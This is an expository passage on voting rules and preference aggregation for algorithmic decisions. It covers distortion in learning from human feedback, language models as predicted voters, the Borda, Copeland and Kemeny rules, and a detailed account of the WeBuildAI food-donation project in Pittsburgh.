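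The planner might prioritize people's average satisfaction over voting requirements, but pairwise comparisons can't reliably measure that average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people, two alternatives and unlimited answers, any method's estimate of the alternatives' average scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much satisfaction people can lose as a result. It assumes that each person's satisfaction with an alternative lies between 0 and 1, and that each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number β measures how reliably people choose the option that satisfies them more. The loss, called distortion, is the highest possible average satisfaction divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case.

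If each person answers one question, their theorem states that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many alternatives. They also prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
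| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people answer more reliably, because their inconsistency reveals how strongly they feel. In this model, people waver when they care little. Someone who always picks an option they find slightly better gives the same answers as someone who finds it vastly better. The planner can benefit from inconsistency only if it reflects weak preferences, but people also waver because they are tired or still making up their minds.

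Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It chooses a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. The usual training method can do much worse than the Borda count, because developers limit how far training may move a language model from its original answers. If this limit narrows the choice to two answers that people rarely compared with each other, the reward model may rank them in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

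These figures are for the least favourable mix of people, and the one test on human ratings found much smaller losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. Letting the program serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08. They also prove that their method eventually meets the limit D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. A chatbot can give different answers to different users, but a food charity can't send the same load to two pantries.

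### Language models as predicted voters

A planner could also use a language model to predict how each person would vote. A linear model is limited to the features in the questionnaire, but a language model can also take in text, such as a note that a pantry's freezer broke yesterday or a volunteer's own account of what matters to her.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) measured how accurate such predictions are. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and on facts such as their age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.68 per cent of the time, and three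 others were right about 70 per cent of the time. The models generally did better than assuming that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics.

The 77 per cent isn't comparable with the food project's 90 per cent, because the language models had no examples of choices by the people they were predicting. They would make the same prediction for any two voters with the same profile, so they share the main weakness of a pooled model. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

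All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without, even after Gudiño and colleagues had balanced the numbers in each group. In a vote based on these predictions, the groups with the least accurate predictions would have their views misreported most often. A planner should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group before counting the predictions as votes.

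A language model may predict people's views better from what they have written than from a list of demographic facts. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion policy. A language model used their answers to predict how far each would agree with new statements, and a voting procedure selected five statements to represent the group. In a second survey of 100 other residents, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a good result for the five statements, but people can be happy with a well-chosen summary even when many of the individual predictions behind it are wrong.

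## Choosing a voting rule

Whatever kind of model predicts the votes, the planner needs a voting rule to combine them, and the choice of rule can decide who gets the food. (Noothigattu and colleagues avoided this choice by averaging everyone's weights, because their model has a property called swap-dominance, which makes almost all reasonable rules agree.)

### What each rule rewards

In the original example, three volunteers rank A over B over C, and two pantry workers rank B over C over A. Four common rules score these rankings as follows:

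| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Borda | Alternatives ranked lower, added up over all voters | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten in one-on-one majority votes | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Kemeny | Disagreements with the voters (fewest wins) | 4 | 5 | 10 | A |

Kemeny's method chooses the collective ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Each pair of options that a voter ranks in the opposite order counts as one disagreement. Here the method chooses A, B, C, which has four disagreements because both pantry workers put B and C above A. The best ranking with B first has five, and the best with C first has ten.

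Plurality favours alternatives with keen supporters, even if everyone else dislikes them. It also penalises similar alternatives, because they split the first places. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. The other three rules elect Kasich. Two pantries in the same poor district could split the staff's first places in the same way.

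Copeland's method scores an alternative by how many others it beats, so a win by one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. Kemeny's method takes the size of each majority into account, which matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose five voters rank three pantries ABC, four rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. Majorities prefer A to B by 7 to 4, B to C by 9 to 2 and C to A by 6 to 5. Copeland's method produces a three-way tie. Kemeny's method returns the ranking ABC, which overrules only the narrowest majority. The Borda count elects B, with 13 points to A's 12. Kemeny's method takes more computing than the others, since even ten pantries have over 3.6 million possible rankings. Programs can avoid checking every ranking, but no known way of doing so is fast for every set of votes.

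The Borda count elects the alternative with the highest average position in the voters' rankings. It can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as it does with the five voters, but unlike plurality, it never elects an alternative that loses to each of the others one-on-one. Such an alternative wins fewer than half of its pairwise comparisons across all voters, so its Borda score must be below average.

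Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues that the Borda count does well because it uses more information than first places or pairwise votes alone. That is a fair criticism of plurality, but it isn't a reason to prefer Borda to Kemeny's method, since both need only the number of voters who prefer each alternative to each other alternative. They use these numbers differently. When comparing A with B, the Borda count also considers how each does against C.

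None of the four rules guarantees a minority any share of the decisions, which is the purpose of proportional rules.

### Adding and removing alternatives

If pantry C closes, the Borda winner changes from B to A, even though nobody changes their mind about A and B. With two alternatives, the Borda count is a majority vote, so A wins 3 to 2. C affects the result despite having no chance of winning because the pantry workers rank it between B and A. Each of them therefore gives B two points more than A, but would give B only one point more without C.

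Now suppose C stays open and a slightly worse pantry opens next door, and all five voters rank it just behind C. The scores become A 9, B 12, C 7 and the new pantry 2, so B's lead grows from one point to three. If the new pantry were a near-copy of A instead, A would win, as it did in the pooled model, with 11 points to B's 9.

Whoever writes the menu (the list of alternatives for a decision) therefore has some power over the winner. This power is greater when models cast the votes, because the organiser can calculate the result for any menu before choosing one. A menu can also change the winner by accident. Pantry A is a 5-minute drive away, B 15 minutes and C 25. If the charity excluded every pantry more than 20 minutes away, C would be removed and the food would go to A instead of B, although both are within the limit. A charity that uses the Borda count should decide which pantries are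 eligible before a load arrives, and say whether two sites run by the same pantry count as one.

Copeland's and Kemeny's methods avoid this problem when there is a Condorcet winner, because the majority vote between A and B doesn't depend on the other options. They lose this advantage when majorities form a cycle. In the example with eleven voters, Kemeny's method ranks A first, but if B closed, C would beat A by 6 to 5.

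Orderly preferences don't help the Borda count much. The five voters' rankings fit a single scale from near to far, which is enough to prevent a majority cycle, but the Borda winner still depends on whether C is an option. According to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024), removing losing alternatives is guaranteed to leave the Borda winner unchanged only if preferences are restricted so that at most two alternatives could be anyone's first choice.

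### Ranking a rival last

Voters can also change the Borda winner by misreporting their preferences. If the three volunteers falsely rank C second, the scores become A 6, C 5 and B 4, and A wins. The pantry workers prefer C to A, so if they expect this, they can rank C first. The scores are then C 7, A 6 and B 2, and the food goes to C, although all five voters prefer B.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule that can elect any of three or more alternatives sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. But rules differ in how easily people can exploit them. Under plurality, Copeland or Kemeny, the pantry workers could not stop A from winning by misreporting, because three of the five voters rank it first.

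When models cast the votes, a volunteer can't submit a false ranking for today's load. She would have to mislead her model beforehand through her survey answers, without knowing which loads would arrive. The planner could also notice the lie in the model's weights. B is nearer than C and in a poorer district, so a model based on driving time and poverty can rank A first, C second and B last only if it counts poverty against a pantry. That weight would affect the volunteer's votes on every later load.

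That makes a lie about one load unattractive, but a group could still agree to exaggerate its general views. Naamani-Dery and colleagues found few opportunities to misreport in their own tests, but they cite earlier work showing that the Borda count creates more opportunities when voters reveal only part of their rankings. Virtual democracy also lets the people who maintain the models cheat. A voter never sees the ballot her model casts, so she might never know if a staff member changed a weight. The planner could let people look up how their own models voted.

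### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Arrow's independence condition rules out any influence of a third option, z, on the choice between x and y. Maskin argues that this is too strict, because z's position can reveal how strongly someone prefers x to y. In his example, 45 per cent of voters rank x over z over y, and 55 per cent rank y over x over z. With 100 voters, x leads y by 145 Borda points to 110. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y leads by 155 to 145, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Maskin thinks this change is reasonable, because the first group's preference for x over y is probably weaker when they rank nothing between the two.

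This inference holds on average if an observer has no prior reason to expect one alternative to be better than another. For instance, suppose a person's satisfaction with each of three pantries is an independent random number between 0 and 1. On average, her satisfaction will differ by 0.5 between her favourite and her last choice, but by only 0.25 between pantries next to each other in her ranking.

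Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The collective ranking of x and y may depend on how each voter ranks x against y and on how many alternatives she puts between them, but on nothing else. (Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, proposed a similar condition.) He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition together with six others:

- The rule accepts any individual rankings.
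- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all alternatives alike.
- If x rises relative to y in someone's ranking, x can't fall behind y as a result, and if the two were tied, x now leads.
- If several separate groups each produce the same collective ranking without ties, its top alternative also wins when the groups vote together.
- The lead can't pass from one alternative to another without a tie in between.

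According to Maskin, nearly every familiar rule meets these six, so the condition about alternatives in between singles out the Borda count. His proof assumes an infinite number of voters. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, considers a finite number of voters and at least four alternatives. He proves that only three rules satisfy Maskin's weaker condition, accept any rankings, and treat all voters and all alternatives equally: the Borda count, its reverse and a rule that always declares a tie. Of these, only the ordinary Borda count respects unanimous preferences.

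For exactly three alternatives, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that differ greatly from the Borda count but still satisfy the weaker condition and treat voters and alternatives equally. Maskin's condition about separate groups excludes one such rule.

A food charity can reasonably accept the argument about strength of preference if it chooses a voting rule before it knows which pantries will be on the menu, but the argument fails when someone designs the menu. The new pantry next to C put an extra place between B and A in the pantry workers' rankings without changing how they felt about either. A charity with individual models also has each person's scores for the pantries, so it doesn't have to guess strength of preference from positions, though comparing one person's scores with another's is still difficult. The Borda count also compares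 strength of preference between people, because one voter who puts x two places above y cancels out two voters who put y one place above x.

Maskin also says that his condition prevents spoilers, but he counts an alternative as a spoiler only if some voters change the winner by moving it from the bottom of their rankings to the top. Pantry C is nobody's first choice, so it isn't a spoiler by this definition, but whether A or B gets the food still depends on whether C is an option. Finally, a charity that gives volunteers and staff different weights no longer treats all voters alike. A weighted Borda count meets the remaining conditions, but Maskin leaves open which other rules do.

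### Choosing a rule for imperfect predictions

Kahng and colleagues defend the Borda count for a different reason. They looked for a rule that would probably give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. Their model treats each predicted ranking as a noisy copy of that voter's true ranking. It uses a formula that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957:

P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

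Here d is the number of pairs the prediction gets wrong, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the noise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual Mallows model assumes a single correct ranking for the whole group, but Kahng and colleagues give each voter her own.

Suppose φ is 1/9 and there are three pantries. The predicted ranking matches the true ranking 80 per cent of the time. Each of the two rankings with one pair in the wrong order has a probability of 8.9 per cent, each of the two with two pairs in the wrong order has 1.0 per cent, and the exact reverse of the true ranking has 0.1 per cent. Two pantries that are next to each other in the true ranking are predicted in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 90 per cent.

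The models in the food project were also right about 90 per cent of the time, but that figure was an average over pairs that weren't necessarily neighbours. Pantries far apart in a ranking are easier to put in the right order. Kahng and colleagues therefore introduce a number κ and assume that the measured accuracy applies to the pair of pantries ranked first and κth. If κ is 10, an accuracy of 90 per cent implies that φ is about 0.71 and that the models order neighbours correctly only 58 per cent of the time.

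Their first theorem is about the Borda count. For any accuracy above 50 per cent and any positive number ε, there is a constant T with the following property. If x's true Borda score per voter is at least 2s higher than y's, where s is at least Tκ log κ, then n predicted rankings will put x above y with a probability of at least

1 − εⁿ

With 20 voters and an ε of 1/2, the chance of a mistake is below one in a million, but this is guaranteed only when the lead is large. By the proof, a lead of about 5 points per voter is enough at this ε if the models get neighbours right 90 per cent of the time. If κ is 10, the lead has to be about 54 points. A charity with hundreds of recipients may see leads of that size, but with four pantries the largest possible lead is 3 points, which is too small for these calculations to give any guarantee.

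### How a true majority can disappear

The second theorem concerns "pairwise-majority consistent" rules, which include Copeland's and Kemeny's methods. When the one-on-one majority votes produce a ranking without ties or cycles, these rules return that ranking. Kahng and colleagues prove that using predictions can change the result of any such rule, even when every majority leads by a substantial share of the voters. For any amount of noise and any number of alternatives above two, they construct true rankings for which the predicted majorities almost certainly give a different result if there are enough voters.

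Their construction is easiest to follow with four alternatives:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | x | y | z | w |
| 46% | y | z | w | x |

A true majority of 54 per cent prefers x to y. Suppose again that the models get neighbours right 90 per cent of the time, so φ is 1/9. For voters in the larger group, x and y are neighbours, so their models reverse the two 10 per cent of the time. In the smaller group, x and y are at opposite ends. The probability of reversing the alternatives in places 1 and k is

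f(k) = 1 + (k − 1)/(1 − φ^(k−1)) − k/(1 − φ^k)

For k = 4, this is only 0.35 per cent. Expected support for x over y is therefore

0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.0035 ≈ 0.49

The errors nearly all favour y, so they don't cancel out, and adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. The predicted majority prefers y about 61 per cent of the time with 100 voters and about 96 per cent of the time with 1,000.

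The Borda count elects y with either the true or the predicted rankings. Per voter, y's true score is 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × 3 = 2.46 and x's is 0.54 × 3 = 1.62. The predicted rankings give expected scores of 2.39 for y and 1.61 for x. But 54 per cent of voters prefer x to y, so this stability is no advantage to anyone who thinks the majority's choice should win.

The Borda count can make the same kind of mistake, but over a much narrower range. If the first group's share is between 50 and about 55.4 per cent, x has a true majority over y but loses it in the expected predictions. The Borda count fails in this way only when the share is between 75 and about 75.4 per cent, where x has the higher true score but y has the higher expected score. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems aren't directly comparable, because a lead in Borda points is not the same as a lead in votes.

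### How often errors change the result

Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. The voters' true rankings clustered around a single ranking or were split 70 to 30 or 50 to 50 between that ranking and its reverse. The researchers then added noise to every ranking and measured how often the Borda count reversed a pair of alternatives.

When all the true rankings clustered around one ranking and φ was 0.3 or less, no pair changed places. At φ = 0.4, the error rate stayed below 1 per cent. At φ = 0.9, where the models barely do better than chance at ordering neighbours, nearly tied pairs changed places roughly 40 per cent of the time. In every case, the error rate fell quickly as the difference in true Borda scores grew.

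If the food project's 90 per cent is an average over all pairs of 40 pantries, φ is about 0.7. At that value, the simulated Borda count reversed nearly tied pairs about a third of the time. The planner should therefore treat pantries with almost the same score as tied.

The simulations tested only the Borda count, so they can't show that other rules do worse in ordinary cases. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) compares several rules using random rankings. Each ballot has a small chance of being replaced with a new random ranking, and the table shows how often this changes the winner.

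| Rule | 3 alternatives, 1% replaced | 3 alternatives, 10% replaced | 4 alternatives, 1% replaced | 4 alternatives, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Kemeny's method does almost as well as the Borda count here, but it fails in Kahng and colleagues' construction, as does Copeland's. Random ballots tend to produce close elections, so results would probably change less often under every rule for real groups with clear preferences. Heilman conjectures that, for random ballots, the Borda count is the most stable rule among those that give each alternative an equal chance, give each voter little influence and never elect an alternative that loses to all the others. He has proved this only for three alternatives and ballots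 so corrupted that they hardly resemble the originals.

The Borda count looks fragile under a different test. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) takes the set of rankings most vulnerable to error and randomly swaps two neighbours in one voter's ranking. With ten alternatives, plurality keeps its winner at least 89 per cent of the time, because only a swap between a voter's first and second choices can matter. The figure can be as low as 10 per cent for the Borda count and 11 per cent for Copeland's method. These worst cases are ties, in which almost any swap gives another alternative a one-point lead. Changing the winner among tied alternatives does little harm, so a planner should worry more about errors that overturn a clear lead.

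Kahng and colleagues expect their first theorem to extend to other rules that give more points for each higher place, such as 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Their theorems therefore don't single out the Borda count from that family. Kahng and colleagues preferred the Borda count partly because it is practical and easy to explain.

### Errors that all the models share

These results assume that the models' errors are independent. The proof of the first theorem multiplies the voters' error probabilities, which is why the risk falls so quickly as voters are added. In practice, the models may all lack the same fact or contain the same outdated poverty figure.

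Suppose that 60 of 100 voters prefer pantry B to pantry A and each voter's model is right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the models predict 58 votes for B on average, and A wins by mistake in only about three of every thousand decisions. Now suppose that the models are perfect except on the one load in ten that needs a freezer, because none of them accounts for B's freezer being broken. Every voter would choose A for those loads, but the models still predict the usual 60 to 40 split, so the food goes to B. The models of the 60 voters who usually prefer B are still right 90 per cent of the time, yet one load in ten goes to the wrong pantry. Adding voters would not correct this shared error, and neither would changing the voting rule, because with two alternatives all four rules amount to a majority vote.

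With three alternatives, some rules withstand a particular shared error better than others. If missing information makes all five models rank C one place too high, the Borda scores become A 6, B 2 and C 7, the same as when both groups misreported. C then wins under Borda, while Copeland's and Kemeny's methods still elect A. If the models instead rank A one place too low wherever they can, the volunteers' ballots become B, A, C, and B wins under all four rules. This error changes the winner under every rule except Borda. The Borda count's stability against independent errors therefore doesn't protect it against shared ones.

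The planner can look for shared errors by giving many participants the same test comparisons. If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent of the comparisons. If both are wrong on 8 per cent, the errors probably have a common cause. Asking participants about the comparisons that both models get wrong may reveal what the models are missing.

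### Testing other rules and menus

A planner can find out how much its choices matter by running the same votes through several rules and menus. For the five voters, the winners are:

| Menu or error | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A | A |
| A, B and C | A | B | A | A |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of C | A | B | A | A |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of A | A | A | A | A |
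| A, B and C, with C one place too high in every model | A | C | A | A |
| A, B and C, with A one place too low wherever possible | B | B | B | B |

The planner shouldn't simply pick the pantry that appears most often in the table. Plurality, Copeland and Kemeny all elect any alternative that a majority ranks first, so tallying them separately would count that principle three times. The table is more useful for finding why the results differ. If the predictions are right, B wins only under the Borda count, and only when C is an option and a near-copy of A is not. The charity therefore has to decide whether a majority's first choice should beat a pantry that nobody ranks last, and whether C should be an option.

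It should make those decisions before seeing the winner. A practical procedure would be:

1. Write down the voting rule and the conditions for including a pantry on the menu.
2. Run past loads through the other rules, and through menus with one losing pantry removed or a near-copy added.
3. Add random errors to the models at their measured accuracy, then test a few errors that all the models share.
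4. Report how often the winner changes, and which change caused it.

If the winner changes for 4 loads out of 200, the choice of rule hardly matters, and the charity can pick the one that is easiest to explain. If it changes for 60, the charity should show stakeholders some of those loads and ask which result they would defend. Once the system is running, it can use the written rule for most loads and send a load to a staff member when the top two pantries are nearly tied or a small change in the menu would reverse their order.

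## Voting on every decision: food donations in Pittsburgh

In the WeBuildAI project, Lee and colleagues spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, recruiting participants, modelling each one and combining the models' votes with the Borda count. The charity wanted help because on a busy day each dispatcher (an employee who decides where the food goes) had to place more than 100 donations. It also wanted to spread the food more evenly, since 20 per cent of recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of donations. Lee and colleagues attribute this unintended imbalance partly to memory, because dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently sent food to.

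### The participants and the eight features

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers answered the replies in the order they arrived. The 23 participants were all three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting as one a couple who answered together) and six people from donors such as grocery stores and school canteens. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

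The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients seldom know where a pantry's food comes from, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Eight staff members from recipient organisations spoke for them instead, though one worked at an animal shelter. A short briefing could have told clients where the food comes from and how far volunteers drive, and clients already know whether they can use the food they receive. The researchers planned to include them in a later version.

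The features came from an earlier study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, which examined what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. The researchers kept the ones that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the organisation serves each month
- median household income in the clients' neighbourhood
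- the poverty rate there
- access to fresh food there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- its number of donations in the past three months
- whether the food is a common kind, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat

People in the earlier study also cared about how fast an organisation could hand out food, but that isn't on the list. The researchers deliberately left out addresses and types of organisation, from which people might have guessed the clients' race, gender or age.

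### Two models of the same person

In the first session, each participant spent an hour thinking aloud while comparing 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers, with one weight per feature. They also tried more flexible models because some people preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a single weight can't express. With so few answers per person, the simple model predicted best.

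Fifteen participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to different levels of each feature. They tried the rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. Writing the rule changed some people's views. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the researchers could refit the learned model.

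Finally, the 15 participants chose which model should represent them. The researchers labelled the two models X and Y to hide which was which, showed both as graphs and went through every test pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it matched 76 per cent of his test answers and the learned model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers.

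One dispatcher produced two quite different models. When she answered comparisons, she thought of real deliveries and prioritised practical matters such as travel time. The rule she wrote favoured poor and low-income areas. She said the written rule appealed to her as a way to get beyond her operational habits, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while comparisons bring out the emotions and constraints of the job. Neither model records what she did at work, so the difference between them doesn't show that she said one thing and did another. Her comparisons may have combined what she valued with what she thought volunteers would tolerate, and a single weight on travel time can't separate the two.

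The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons per person. Averaging their published figures by group gives this table:

| Group | People tested | Learned model correct | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| All | 14 | 83% | 78% |

The overall 83 per cent is lower than the roughly 90 per cent that Kahng and colleagues reported for the same project, mostly because of two volunteers. For one of them, the learned model was right 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while her own rule was right 80 per cent of the time. The test also favours the learned models, because its questions had the same form as those used to fit them. If comparisons made the dispatcher think about travel time, the test comparisons would do so again, and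 her written rule would look inaccurate even if it described her considered view.

Eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, but their models still voted. Four of the six donor models came from people who had completed only the first individual session and had never written a rule or chosen between models.

### Why the staff got almost half the vote

All but one participant thought a group's weight should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' proposals and divided 100 votes among the groups accordingly, then split each group's votes evenly among its members.

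| Group | Members | Votes for the group | Votes per member | Votes for the group if all 23 counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 | 13 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 26 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 26 |

Each staff member therefore counted about five times as much as someone from a recipient organisation, and more than eight times as much as a donor. In a choice between two pantries, the three staff models and any two recipient models would have 52 votes, enough to outvote the models of the other 18 participants.

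Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last because donors have no further role once the food leaves their premises. Participants wanted recipients to have a say because recipients have to accept the donations, and volunteers because they deal with both donors and recipients.

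This does partly defeat the purpose. The charity asked for help because its employees' decisions had produced a lopsided distribution, and the new system gave those employees nearly half the vote. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them about what is feasible rather than what is fair, and some of it was doubtful. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one gave travel time and recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complain. (The volunteers may, of course, have been more generous in the survey than they would be on the road.)

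The staff's 46 per cent share of the vote was still a large reduction, since they had previously made all the decisions. They also didn't vote as a bloc, since some favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. The participants set the weights themselves, with each person's proposal counting equally in the average. That is better than having the researchers choose, though recipients who depend on a charity for food may hesitate to propose a small share for its employees. A planner could respect the staff's knowledge by letting them rule out deliveries that won't work, and then give the groups more equal votes on the rest. Lee and colleagues published results for only one set of weights, which don't show how often equal votes would have sent the food elsewhere.

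The participants also approved of the Borda count, some because it gave every organisation a score and others because it seemed democratic. Their approval is weak evidence for the rule, because the researchers had not explained any other voting rule to them. Three people said they found it hard to think of an alternative.

### A test on 1,760 past donations

Lee and colleagues ran all 23 models on the donations that the charity had placed over five months in 2018. For each donation, the program left out organisations that didn't take that type of food or would be closed, and the models voted on the rest. The researchers compared the results with the dispatchers' choices and with random choices among the eligible organisations.

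| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all. Random choice scored 32. It gives some organisations more donations than others by luck, so with 1,760 donations and 380 organisations it would score about 26 even if every organisation could take every load. Lee and colleagues regard 32 as close to the minimum under the real constraints, but having organisations take turns would probably score lower.

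Distances fell even though the food went to more organisations and poorer areas. This was possible because the dispatchers had often picked whoever was convenient or came to mind, which served neither fairness nor short drives especially well.

However, giving every organisation the same number of donations would leave some people with much less food than others. One participant's after-school programme served 20 clients a month and another's pantry served 500. A typical donation is a carload of about 60 meals, so four donations to each would provide 12 meals per client at the programme and about half a meal at the pantry.

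It's also unclear how much the voting contributed. Two of the eight features record past donations, so most models rank an organisation lower after each delivery. A much simpler rule, such as choosing the nearest organisation that has waited at least a month, might have spread the food just as well. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and compared the votes only with the dispatchers' choices and with random choice.

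The comparison probably also makes the models look better than they are, because the dispatchers' record lists real deliveries, while the models' results are proposals that nobody had to accept. A dispatcher may have called a small pantry first, got no answer and sent the food to a larger one. If small organisations turned down half of what the program offered them, one that received four donations in the simulation would actually receive two, which was the median under the dispatchers.

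Refusals are common elsewhere. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes MealConnect, the online platform through which Feeding America places unscheduled donations. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. Smaller agencies often passed on food they wanted because they had nobody free to check for offers or couldn't collect it, so the organisations that an equitable rule is meant to help may be the most likely to miss out.

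The other uncertainty is how volunteers would respond. Using 412 Food Rescue's data, Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) found that whether a delivery was completed depended partly on the season and the location. The simulation treats every delivery as completed, so it can't show whether drivers would keep accepting trips to the new destinations, or how many would stop volunteering if they disliked those trips.

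### What the dispatcher sees

The researchers added the voting results to the charity's existing software as advice for a dispatcher. After about five seconds, the screen shows the twelve organisations with the highest Borda scores. For each one, it shows the score as a share of the maximum possible and the average rank from each stakeholder group's models. It also highlights any feature on which the organisation is in the top tenth, such as a very high poverty rate.

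The twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see each group's favourite as well. The dispatcher with the two models said she might use the group rankings to break a tie between similar organisations but wouldn't rely on them alone.

Nearly all participants were glad that a person would make the final choice. The same dispatcher said a computer would never know that somebody at one organisation "loves peaches and they make peach pies". The shelter director hoped the rankings would reduce favouritism among dispatchers. The two can't both be fully satisfied, because a dispatcher who is free to use that kind of knowledge is also free to pick a familiar name from the list every time. The staff would then make the final choice as well as having 46 per cent of the vote. The charity could check for favouritism by recording which of the twelve the dispatcher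 picks and why.

Participants generally came to trust the charity and the program more, and eight felt more positive towards the charity or more sympathetic to its difficulties. One dining-service manager considered the program fair because he had come to know the researchers, but future participants may never meet the people who built it.

One volunteer trusted the charity less after the researchers showed participants the average model for each group. She saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her, and concluded that they held different principles. She still called the program fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she doubted whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

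She may have been partly mistaken about the staff. One of them, the dispatcher, had written a rule that prioritised poverty and income, then set it aside as impractical. The averaged graph left that rule out because it showed only the models people had chosen. Hiding the graphs would have protected her trust, but it would also have hidden a real disagreement over how to run the service. The charity would have done better to show both of the dispatcher's models and let the dispatcher explain the difference.

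### What the charity used instead

The voting models don't seem to have gone into daily use. In 2019, Lee and colleagues described a field trial as their next step, but the performance figures in Procaccia's 2026 lecture on the project still come from historical data. 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the tool and comes from Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the charity and its counterparts in other cities use. Dispatchers were still routing every delivery on the platform in 2023.

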